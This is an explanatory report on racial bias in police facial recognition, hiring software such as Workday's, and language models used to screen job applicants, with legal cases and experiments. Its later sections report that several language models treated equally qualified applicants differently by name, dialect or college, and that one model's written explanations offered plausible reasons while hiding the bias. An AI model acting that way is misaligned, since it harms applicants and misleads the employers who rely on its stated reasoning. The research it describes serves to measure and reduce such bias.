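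The Home Office's main response to the bias is a new algorithm. In December 2025 it planned operational tests for early 2026 and expected the software to enter service that year. But according to the department's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, forces can begin adopting it only from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned the old one was biased. The department now describes the replacement as "without bias", having earlier claimed only that it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old software also produced no false positives at a setting of 0.9, so a good result at one setting will protect people only if police use that setting.

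On the same day, the government responded to a public consultation on the law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the police and a new independent oversight body. If a force broke the rules, that body could ask a court to stop it from using a technology. Independent testing for bias by age, sex and race would become compulsory.

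Compulsory testing would not by itself have prevented the 2024 decision, because the Home Office had already commissioned a test and the police chiefs knew the result. A duty to tell the regulator, or a rule about who may lower a threshold, might have made more difference. The proposals have not yet become law. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed them in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what oversight would mean in practice, how national standards would emerge and whether the new body would have enough money.

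### What US government tests found

Most of the technical evidence from the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests face recognition software for any developer that submits it. In NIST's best-known work on race, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people.

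Much of the study concerned one-to-one matching, where software checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. For many algorithms, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others, a finding that CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) still uses to describe the technology. West African, East African and East Asian faces generally had higher rates, and Eastern European faces had the lowest. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did not have higher rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data affect the error rates.

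Results varied more for police searches, which compare one picture with many. Black women had the highest false positive rates in the tests on American mugshots, much as they did in the British test six years later. But a few algorithms, including some of the most accurate, had no detectable gap between groups. The bias is therefore not inherent in comparing faces, and police forces can consider it when choosing software.

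Developers have improved their products greatly since 2019, so those rates do not describe the software police can buy now, but relative gaps remain. According to a Federation of American Scientists figure cited by CaraComp, the top-performing system as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The two groups differ widely in age, sex and origin, and the ratio does not show how common the errors are. If the rate for the men were one in a million, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800. That might matter little when software compares two pictures, but a search makes millions of comparisons.

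### From a watch theft to a wrongful arrest

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how a bad match can pass through several human checks. In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola store in the city. Michigan State Police searched for the thief's face using a dim still from the shop's camera. The possible matches included an old driving licence photograph of Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which later represented him, he was the ninth-best match.

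A Detroit detective showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's. The contractor had seen the theft only in the same footage, but she picked out Williams, and the police used her choice to obtain an arrest warrant. In January 2020 officers handcuffed him on his front lawn while his wife and two young daughters watched, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the picture of the thief next to his own face to show that they were different men. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later.

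The line-up mostly repeated the search rather than providing independent evidence. Normally, a suspect is in a line-up because of something other than his face, such as a fingerprint or a link to a getaway car, so a witness who recognises him adds new information. Williams was there because software had picked him out for resembling the man in the footage. A witness comparing the six photographs with that footage would probably pick him for the same reason, whether or not he was guilty.

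Detroit police made similar mistakes with Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her for a carjacking, although no one had described the suspect as pregnant. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey, and Alonzo Sawyer spent nine in Maryland. Randal Quran Reid was jailed for six days in Georgia over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. All five are Black. By early 2024 the Innocence Project, a US organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, had counted at least seven known cases, six of them involving Black people.

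The exception was Harvey Murphy, a white man whom Houston police jailed over an armed robbery. According to his lawsuit, he was in California at the time. Reporters have since found further cases. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, a Black man, in April 2025 over an indecent exposure, even though he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps, a white grandmother in Tennessee, over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time.

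### Why counting the cases cannot settle the cause

The racial pattern of these arrests is not a reliable measure of the software's bias, because it could also arise from differences in how often police search for suspects of each race. Suppose police in one city run 8,000 searches for Black suspects and 2,000 for white suspects, and one search in 1,000 in each group leads to a wrongful arrest. Suppose police in another city run 5,000 searches for each group, but searches for Black suspects lead to wrongful arrests four times as often, at 1.6 per 1,000 against 0.4. Police in both cities will wrongly arrest eight Black people and two white people.

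Detroit is probably like the first city in that its police search mostly for Black faces. More than three-quarters of its residents are Black, and the police department's figures from 2020 showed that nearly all the faces it searched for belonged to Black people. Three of the six Black people in the Innocence Project's count were arrested there. Even software with equal error rates for all groups would have led to mostly Black people being wrongly arrested in Detroit. But the NIST and British tests give good reason to think that uneven error rates add to the effect.

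Police conduct also matters. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 police departments had arrested people after a software match, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In several of the known cases, officers could have avoided the arrest by checking an alibi, a phone's location or the suspect's height. Some Kentucky judges seemed quicker to believe a moderate risk score when the defendant was Black. If officers treat face recognition matches the same way, arrests would be unequal even if the software's error rate were the same for every race.

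The count also misses people, because a defendant may never learn that police used a face search, and someone who pleads guilty to end a case quickly is unlikely to appear in a newspaper as a victim of mistaken identity. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the dozen or so known arrests without knowing how many searches police run, whom they search for and what happens to each candidate match. British inspectors found that forces were not always keeping records of this kind.

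### Detroit's settlement

Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed by a line-up. They must have independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put that person's picture in a line-up. Officers must be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and the department agreed to review the cases since 2017 in which it had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

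Britain's brief use of a higher threshold reduced the number of false candidates, whereas Detroit's rules limit what officers can do with a candidate. Detroit's rule on line-ups would very likely have prevented Williams's arrest, since the police had no other evidence against him. It would also protect people whatever the cause of the false match, which is useful when nobody can separate software errors from police errors. But the rule applies only in Detroit, and the person most likely to notice a breach is a defendant whose lawyer knows to ask about a face recognition search.

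Detroit police have run fewer face searches since the settlement. The rules may have discouraged searches that were unlikely to lead to usable evidence, but a fall in crime or greater caution after three lawsuits could also explain the decline.

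## Hiring software in court: Mobley v. Workday

Amazon's CV-scoring program is the best-known early example of hiring software that learned bias from past decisions. After learning from the CVs of mostly male applicants, it marked down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's club". Amazon abandoned the project, and the public learned of it only in 2018, when insiders told Reuters. They described bias against women, so the case is not direct evidence of racial bias. But Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, cited it in a lawsuit that is probably the most important American test of who is responsible for such software.

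Amazon built its program for its own recruiters, whereas Workday, the company Mobley sued, sells software to thousands of employers. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far mostly concern who can sue, whom they can sue and what evidence they can see.

### What happens before a recruiter looks

Someone who clicks on a job advertisement often lands on a Workday page within the employer's website, where they create an account and upload a CV. Some employers add a personality or skills test. Two different kinds of automation may then act on the application.

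An automatic rejection can come from a fixed rule that the employer writes. In a March 2025 court filing, Workday gave the example of a customer that automatically rejects every applicant who says they won't relocate. The software sends the rejection email immediately or after a delay, and no AI is involved.

The other is a set of optional AI features. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills listed in the job posting and the application, and reports how well they match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which brings up past applicants for recruiters to consider. Recruiters can read every application whatever its grade, but they can also reject candidates in bulk or look only at people recommended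 by someone they know.

Mobley's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes a much more powerful system, which replaces human judgement and screens out Black, disabled and older applicants. He alleges that the tools learn from an employer's existing staff, and recommend fewer people from a protected group if they detect that the employer disfavours it. He also alleges that personality tests disadvantage people with depression or anxiety. Workday replies that it doesn't design or grade such tests, and that the feature Mobley blames for copying employers' preferences only connects customers to other companies' products.

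### Mobley's claims and the first dismissal

Mobley is over forty and has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. He sued in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

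The court dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it, as Proskauer's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* reports. The amended complaint said he had applied to Hewlett Packard for a job whose requirements mirrored those of the contract work he was already doing there, and the company rejected him the next month. He had also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection 55 minutes later. His CV listed Morehouse and a 1995 graduation year, which he argued could act as proxies for his race and age.

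### A vendor as the employer's agent

US job discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that a software vendor was none of these. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in July 2024. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work.

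At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that deliberately sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if vendors could not be liable either, nobody would be. This gap in liability is narrower for disparate impact claims, which do not require proof of intent.

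Her ruling doesn't make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and rejects the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday is different only if its tools recommend some candidates and reject others, as Mobley alleges. At this stage, a judge has to assume the allegations are true.

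Lin dismissed several other claims. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. His intentional discrimination claims failed because he offered no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to disadvantage anyone, and knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. The disparate-impact claims on race, age and disability survived.

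Lin compared Mobley's record to one employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants like him. His record may be enough to start a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence about the software, because a hundred different applicants wouldn't all share the weaknesses of one CV. The plaintiffs estimate that employers received 266 million applications through Workday in 2023 and made 24 million job offers, or about 9 per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, someone who applied for 100 jobs would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting no offers. If each application had only a 3% chance, because the applicant was aiming high or had a CV that put employers off, the chance of getting no offers would be about 5%.

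The number of applications is also in dispute. According to Workday, Mobley testified that he had no record or memory of more than 20. If each application had a 9% chance of success, about 15% of people who applied for 20 jobs would get none of them.

### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, plaintiffs with similar claims can sue together as a "collective", which people must choose to join. This one is open to anyone aged 40 or over who has applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and was "denied employment recommendations". People qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and the software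 either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

Workday objected that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in this period, so a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that if the group was that large, it was because Mobley had plausibly accused Workday of discriminating that widely. She also rejected the argument that members had too little in common because they had applied for different jobs with different qualifications. She reasoned that whether the AI harms older applicants is a question about the whole group, and that the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which applicants can suffer even if they would not have got the job. Individual qualifications could still matter when the court considers damages.

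Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for this kind of certification a "low bar". The only consequence of certification is that the court sends out notices. After the parties have exchanged evidence, Workday can ask the judge to reconsider and break up the collective. More than 15,000 people have joined.

### The rulings of 2026

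In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three more named plaintiffs, along with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Workday again asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, arguing that only existing employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

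This argument had some support in the statutes and in case law. Title VII's clause on discriminatory effects mentions employees and applicants, while the matching clause in the age law mentions only employees. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had read the age law as Workday did, but their rulings do not bind federal courts in California. A judge in Lin's own district had decided the other way in 2017. Workday argued that this decision no longer held after *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges should not defer to a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. On 6 March 2026, Lin ruled for the applicants and wrote that *Loper Bright* did not apply, according to HR Dive.

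Two appeals courts had taken the same position as Workday. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, an employment lawyer's article in HRExaminer, understates the support for that position by describing it as speculation about Congress set against decades of legal analysis. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately. The question could return after a final judgment, but Mobley's race claim doesn't depend on it, because Title VII clearly covers applicants.

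The March ruling also dismissed the California and disability claims but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). On 22 June Lin let the revised claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California's law can apply because Workday allegedly designs and operates its screening tools from its headquarters in the state. Applicants who live elsewhere may therefore be able to sue under it. Lin also revived one woman's claim that Workday had discriminated against her as a cancer survivor with asthma, after she added allegations that the software discriminated through proxies.

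A ruling on evidence may matter more to the outcome than any of these. The plaintiffs asked to see Workday's data from testing its own products for bias, and on 29 May Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. She found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The following month Workday told the press that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, American Bazaar reported. Workday can therefore cite its testing in public while the plaintiffs cannot check the data. Without the privilege, companies might test less, because a lawsuit could expose every bad result. But the privilege leaves the plaintiffs to measure any disparity themselves, from records that other companies own.

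The plaintiffs have since asked the court to let them represent much larger groups, including a class of Black applicants (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Unlike members of the age collective, members of a class generally don't have to sign up, and a judge must examine the evidence more closely before approving a class. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley first sued. So far, the race claim that began the case has advanced less than the age claim.

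### Workday's defence

Workday mainly argues that it sells a product and its customers do the hiring. It compares Workday Recruiting to Microsoft Word, which every customer buys in the same form and uses as it likes. Customers choose what to ask applicants, whether to switch on the AI features and whether to consider the results. Workday denies that its software recommends or screens out anyone. It attributes the late-night rejections to rules that employers set, and says its technology assesses applicants only on their qualifications, never on race, age or disability.

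On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the proposed classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny, which summarises the two filings, the company makes these further points:

- Two different companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data, so there is no single practice to put on trial.
- For the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective, "there is no evidence" that Workday's AI scored them at all, and none has shown an injury traceable to Workday.
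- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

Workday had earlier pointed out that all four people who first joined Mobley admitted applying for some jobs they weren't qualified for, and that one of them had got a job at Target through Workday.

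The comparison between employers damages the plaintiffs' case, but it does not show that the software is unbiased. About four in five of the employers the plaintiffs complained about were not using the features they blame, so a rejection through Workday is weak evidence about its AI. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whether or not the software affected their chances. A fair test would compare how often Black and white applicants, or older and younger ones, passed screening at employers that used a feature and at employers that did not.

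Software can have a disparate impact even when a recruiter makes the decision. Suppose 200 majority and 100 minority applicants apply for a job, and the software grades 50 of the majority applicants and 15 of the minority applicants as "strong". If the recruiter has time to read only the "strong" applications, 25% of the majority and 15% of the minority have their applications read, an impact ratio of 0.6. This happens even though the software has rejected nobody and the recruiter may not know anyone's race. Software that considers only qualifications can also have a disparate impact, because a listed skill or college can be a proxy for race. Whether Workday's grades have any such effect is unknown.

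### Why so few rejected applicants sue

Most rejected applicants don't know whether the employer had switched on an AI feature, what grade they received or whether anyone read their application, even if the page they used carried Workday's name. A quick rejection in the middle of the night might come from a model or from a fixed rule about relocation. After more than three years of litigation, the two sides still disagree about whether the software scored most of the people in the collective.

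An applicant who did know would still have only their own result. The first step of a disparate-impact claim is to show a disparity between groups, which requires records on many other applicants. Workday hosts these records for its customers, but its contracts forbid it to look at confidential applicant data without a court order. The records may also lack the necessary detail, because applicants sometimes leave it out to protect themselves from discrimination. Lin suggested using graduation dates to estimate age, but Mobley testified that he sometimes left his dates of education off his CV so that employers couldn't work out his age.

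It is also hard to know which company to sue. Workday says employers configure the tools and make the decisions, while an employer can say it relied on a product it could not inspect. Both statements might be true, and an applicant who sues only one company may lose because the other was responsible. Lin's agency ruling reduces this risk by making it possible to sue the vendor, and one case against a vendor can cover many employers. But the plaintiff must then show that the same practice applied at all of them, which Workday denies.

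Job applicants in California have tried a different approach against Eightfold, another company whose software assesses candidates for employers. Their suit, filed in January 2026, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for giving people access to their credit files. They argue that Eightfold's assessments are consumer reports, like those a background-check company produces. If so, an employer would need an applicant's permission before obtaining one and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant could also dispute any mistakes.

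The applicants don't have to prove that Eightfold's software is biased. Their main difficulty will probably be showing that a software vendor counts as a reporting agency. If they succeed, job applicants would learn that an employer had used a score and what it was, which Mobley could not find out when he was rejected. They still wouldn't see anyone else's score, so a discrimination claim would need data on other applicants.

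## Language models that rank job applicants: what experiments find

Derek Mobley's lawyers have to work from records that other companies own. Testing a general-purpose language model is much easier, because a researcher can send it thousands of invented applications and count the answers. Since 2023, researchers have found that some models favour white applicants, some favour Black applicants and some have no measurable preference. The results differ partly because the models differ and partly because researchers asked them to do different things.

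### The paired-CV experiment

The method comes from field experiments on human recruiters. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with distinctively white names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) replaced the recruiter with a language model. For each of 6,006 real American job adverts, they built four pairs of profiles. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers gave the model each profile separately and told it to act as a hiring manager and say yes or no to offering the applicant a phone interview.

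Only pairs in which the two names got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, answered yes to only the white name in 953 pairs and to only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the 24,024 pairs tested, so the callback rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names. An earlier field experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies had found a gap of 1.6 points when humans chose.

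The two profiles differ only in the name, so the name must have caused the gap, but this doesn't prove that race did. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name also suggests education, income and citizenship. A model that marks down Latisha may be reacting partly to class, though she loses the interview in either case. Simply having a name on a CV can also affect its rating. In the tests for *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model rated an underqualified CV lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name.

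The prompts are also artificial, because Gao and colleagues gave the model little more than a job title, a company and a place, while an employer would normally supply a full job description.

When some researchers show a model two candidates at once, the candidates' positions can also distort its choice. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose a woman over a man 54.8% of the time, but it chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that CV-search models could be as sensitive to edits unrelated to identity as to a change of race or sex. Such instability is unfair to individuals, but it disadvantages a group only if it hurts that group's members more often than others, and detecting a small difference takes thousands of paired comparisons.

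### Names and dialect in older models

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They put names on 554 CVs, compared them with 571 job descriptions and selected the 10% of CVs closest to each description. If names made no difference, each group would be equally common in that top 10%. White names were significantly more common in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. In every test that compared Black men with white men, the white names were more common.

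These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was, and they depend heavily on the choice of names. White people outnumber Black people in the United States by about 5.5 to 1, so Wilson and Caliskan picked white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the names of Black men. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, and the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

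The models' rankings may therefore have depended on how rare a name was as much as on the race it suggested. A preference for common names would still put Black applicants at a disadvantage if distinctively Black names are rarer among real applicants, as the population figures suggest, and a court could treat that preference as disparate impact.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, looked for prejudice that appears when nobody mentions race. They gave 12 models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the speaker was like. In one pair of texts with the same meaning, the speaker said either "I be so happy" or "I am so happy". When they asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives included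 "intelligent" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, its top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The Nature version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, reports that the models also matched speakers of African American English with considerably less prestigious jobs. Separate tests suggested that the models were not just marking down any dialect or any non-standard grammar. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, made the models' open statements about African Americans more positive but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

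Hofmann and colleagues used texts such as tweets, and few people write CVs in that style. The prejudice would probably matter most where applicants write or speak freely, as in an interview with a chatbot. All of the models tested are now old.

### A penalty for Black men that a race-only test would miss

In one of the largest scoring experiments, An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, added names, and had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score them from 0 to 100. An early version of the study appeared as *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). The team published the final version in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2025 and summarised it in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

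Compared with equally qualified white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. All five models favoured women, and most of them scored Black men below white men. A test that compared only races would have found almost no difference, because the higher scores for Black women nearly cancel out the lower scores for Black men. If each group contains equal numbers of men and women, Black candidates average just 0.07 points less than white ones.

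Even a gap of 0.3 points out of 100 can affect who advances, because many applicants score close to the threshold. If an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants pass, and the penalty reduces a Black man's chance by 1.4 percentage points. If 100,000 Black men applied, about 1,400 would be rejected because of the penalty. The impact ratio between Black and white men would still be about 0.96, so the gap would pass the four-fifths rule.

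### More realistic prompts and newer models

By 2025 many models looked nearly unbiased in simple tests, at least when the prompt told them not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held with a prompt closer to what an employer might write. Marks works at Anthropic, which developed some of the models they tested. They took 111 CVs from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate.

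Karvonen and Marks found that, with a bare prompt, the gap between Black and white candidates was about 2 percentage points or less in four open-weight models. They then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for one of the models, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about as large after the researchers deleted the page's remarks about diversity, which they had suspected were the cause.

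Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviewing Tamika Williams on the grounds that her military IT skills would transfer to a technology company. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, citing his mostly military experience as one of the reasons. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs where changing the name and pronouns had flipped the model's decision, and found no acknowledgement of race or sex in its reasoning. An employer could therefore keep such plausible explanations as proof of fair treatment without detecting the bias.

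Gao and colleagues tested 14 models in 2026. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Model | Released | Callback rate for white names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (no clear gap) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (no clear gap) |

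Gao and colleagues tested 13 models released since the start of 2024. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine gaps are small enough to be chance, given how many models the team tested. Ten of the 12 newer models with results on sex favoured women. The team describes this as a reversal between generations of models, but it tested only one model from before 2024. The newest model it tested is from April 2026, and employers can already buy more capable ones.

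In a study published in November 2026, Keita and colleagues had language models, mostly older ones, estimate salaries from CVs. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, a male and a female version for each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. All five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, while differences by race varied from model to model. Some of the gap between the sexes came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the female versions used ones like "empathetic". When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

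### Why the results point in different directions

Changes in how developers train models probably explain part of the disagreement. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect the cause is post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour and try to correct its biases. Overcorrection at this stage would also fit Gao and colleagues' results, but nobody has confirmed it by comparing the same models before and after post-training.

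This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model can favor women in one experiment and men in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women higher than men in An and colleagues' experiment but advanced men more often, by 1.92 percentage points, in Gao and colleagues'. GPT-4o-mini chose women slightly more often in *Fragile preferences* but estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions of Keita and colleagues' CVs. Choosing whom to interview and estimating a salary are different tasks, and a model that has learned what men and women earn might reproduce the pay gap even if it selects women more often for interviews.

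In An and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women the highest scores. But Black women did worst when Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked several models, including GPT-4, for advice on matters such as negotiating the price of a car. Results also depend on how race is signalled. GPT-4's answers were flattering when the question mentioned African Americans but hostile when only the dialect hinted at them, so a test that uses names may miss prejudice against a way of speaking.

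Results about Black and white Americans do not necessarily apply to minorities elsewhere. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews the limited evidence on India. One study it cites found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another found that changing the caste, region or sex suggested by a name had no significant effect. An employer therefore cannot rely on a published result to predict how its own model will behave with its own prompt and applicants.

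### Instructions, missing names and edited models

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, one of which told the model neither to favour nor to harm disadvantaged groups. With these instructions, gaps between groups stayed close to zero under the bare prompts but reached 12 points under the realistic ones.

Removing names helps only if nothing else in the application reveals the applicant's group. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are not Black. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another that used General Motors as the employer. Mobley alleges that his Morehouse degree counted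 against him, so the same proxy for race might help an applicant with one system and hurt them with another.

An employer could remove colleges from CVs too, but the wording can still hint at an applicant's gender. Wilson and Caliskan cite research finding that women's CVs were more likely to contain words such as "cared" and "volunteered", and men's to contain "repaired" and "competed". *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites studies indicating that human recruiters may also pick up such clues. A program could rewrite every application in the same neutral style, but it might also remove evidence of how well someone writes.

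A third approach changes the model itself. As a model reads a CV, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference between the two averages to find a direction that tracks race. They did the same for sex. While the model judges a CV, their edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If the white average on this scale is 6 and the Black average is 2, every activation gets a value of 4, whoever the candidate is. In symbols, for one direction, the edit is:

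v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is a direction of length one, v·u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint. The part of the activation perpendicular to u stays the same.

The edit typically reduced gaps to under 1 point and always to below 2.5. It also shrank the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction from texts unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and not just judging its prestige.

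The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. With the realistic prompt, the smallest model, Gemma-3 12B, accepted 67% of candidates after the edit, up from 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But even with a gap of 12 points, raising white candidates to the rate for Black candidates would lift the overall average by only 6 points, so the edit probably changed other judgements as well. Karvonen and Marks edited only open models. An employer that rents access to a commercial model usually cannot edit its activations and would need the developer to do it.

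### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

Many employers have a person review what the software recommends. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protects applicants. The team, led from the University of Washington, analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, participants saw a job and five CVs: two from white men, two from equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one from an unsuitable candidate. They had four minutes to pick three candidates. Anyone who rejected the unsuitable one had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

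Participants made their first choice without help. After that they also saw simulated AI recommendations, whose bias the researchers controlled. They based the moderate level on tests of real embedding models. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
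| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favour white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favour non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. They resisted slightly when its recommendations were completely one-sided, but still followed them about 90% of the time. Results for low-paid jobs were similar. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes shifted strongly towards them. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to make choices less stereotyped, by up to 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

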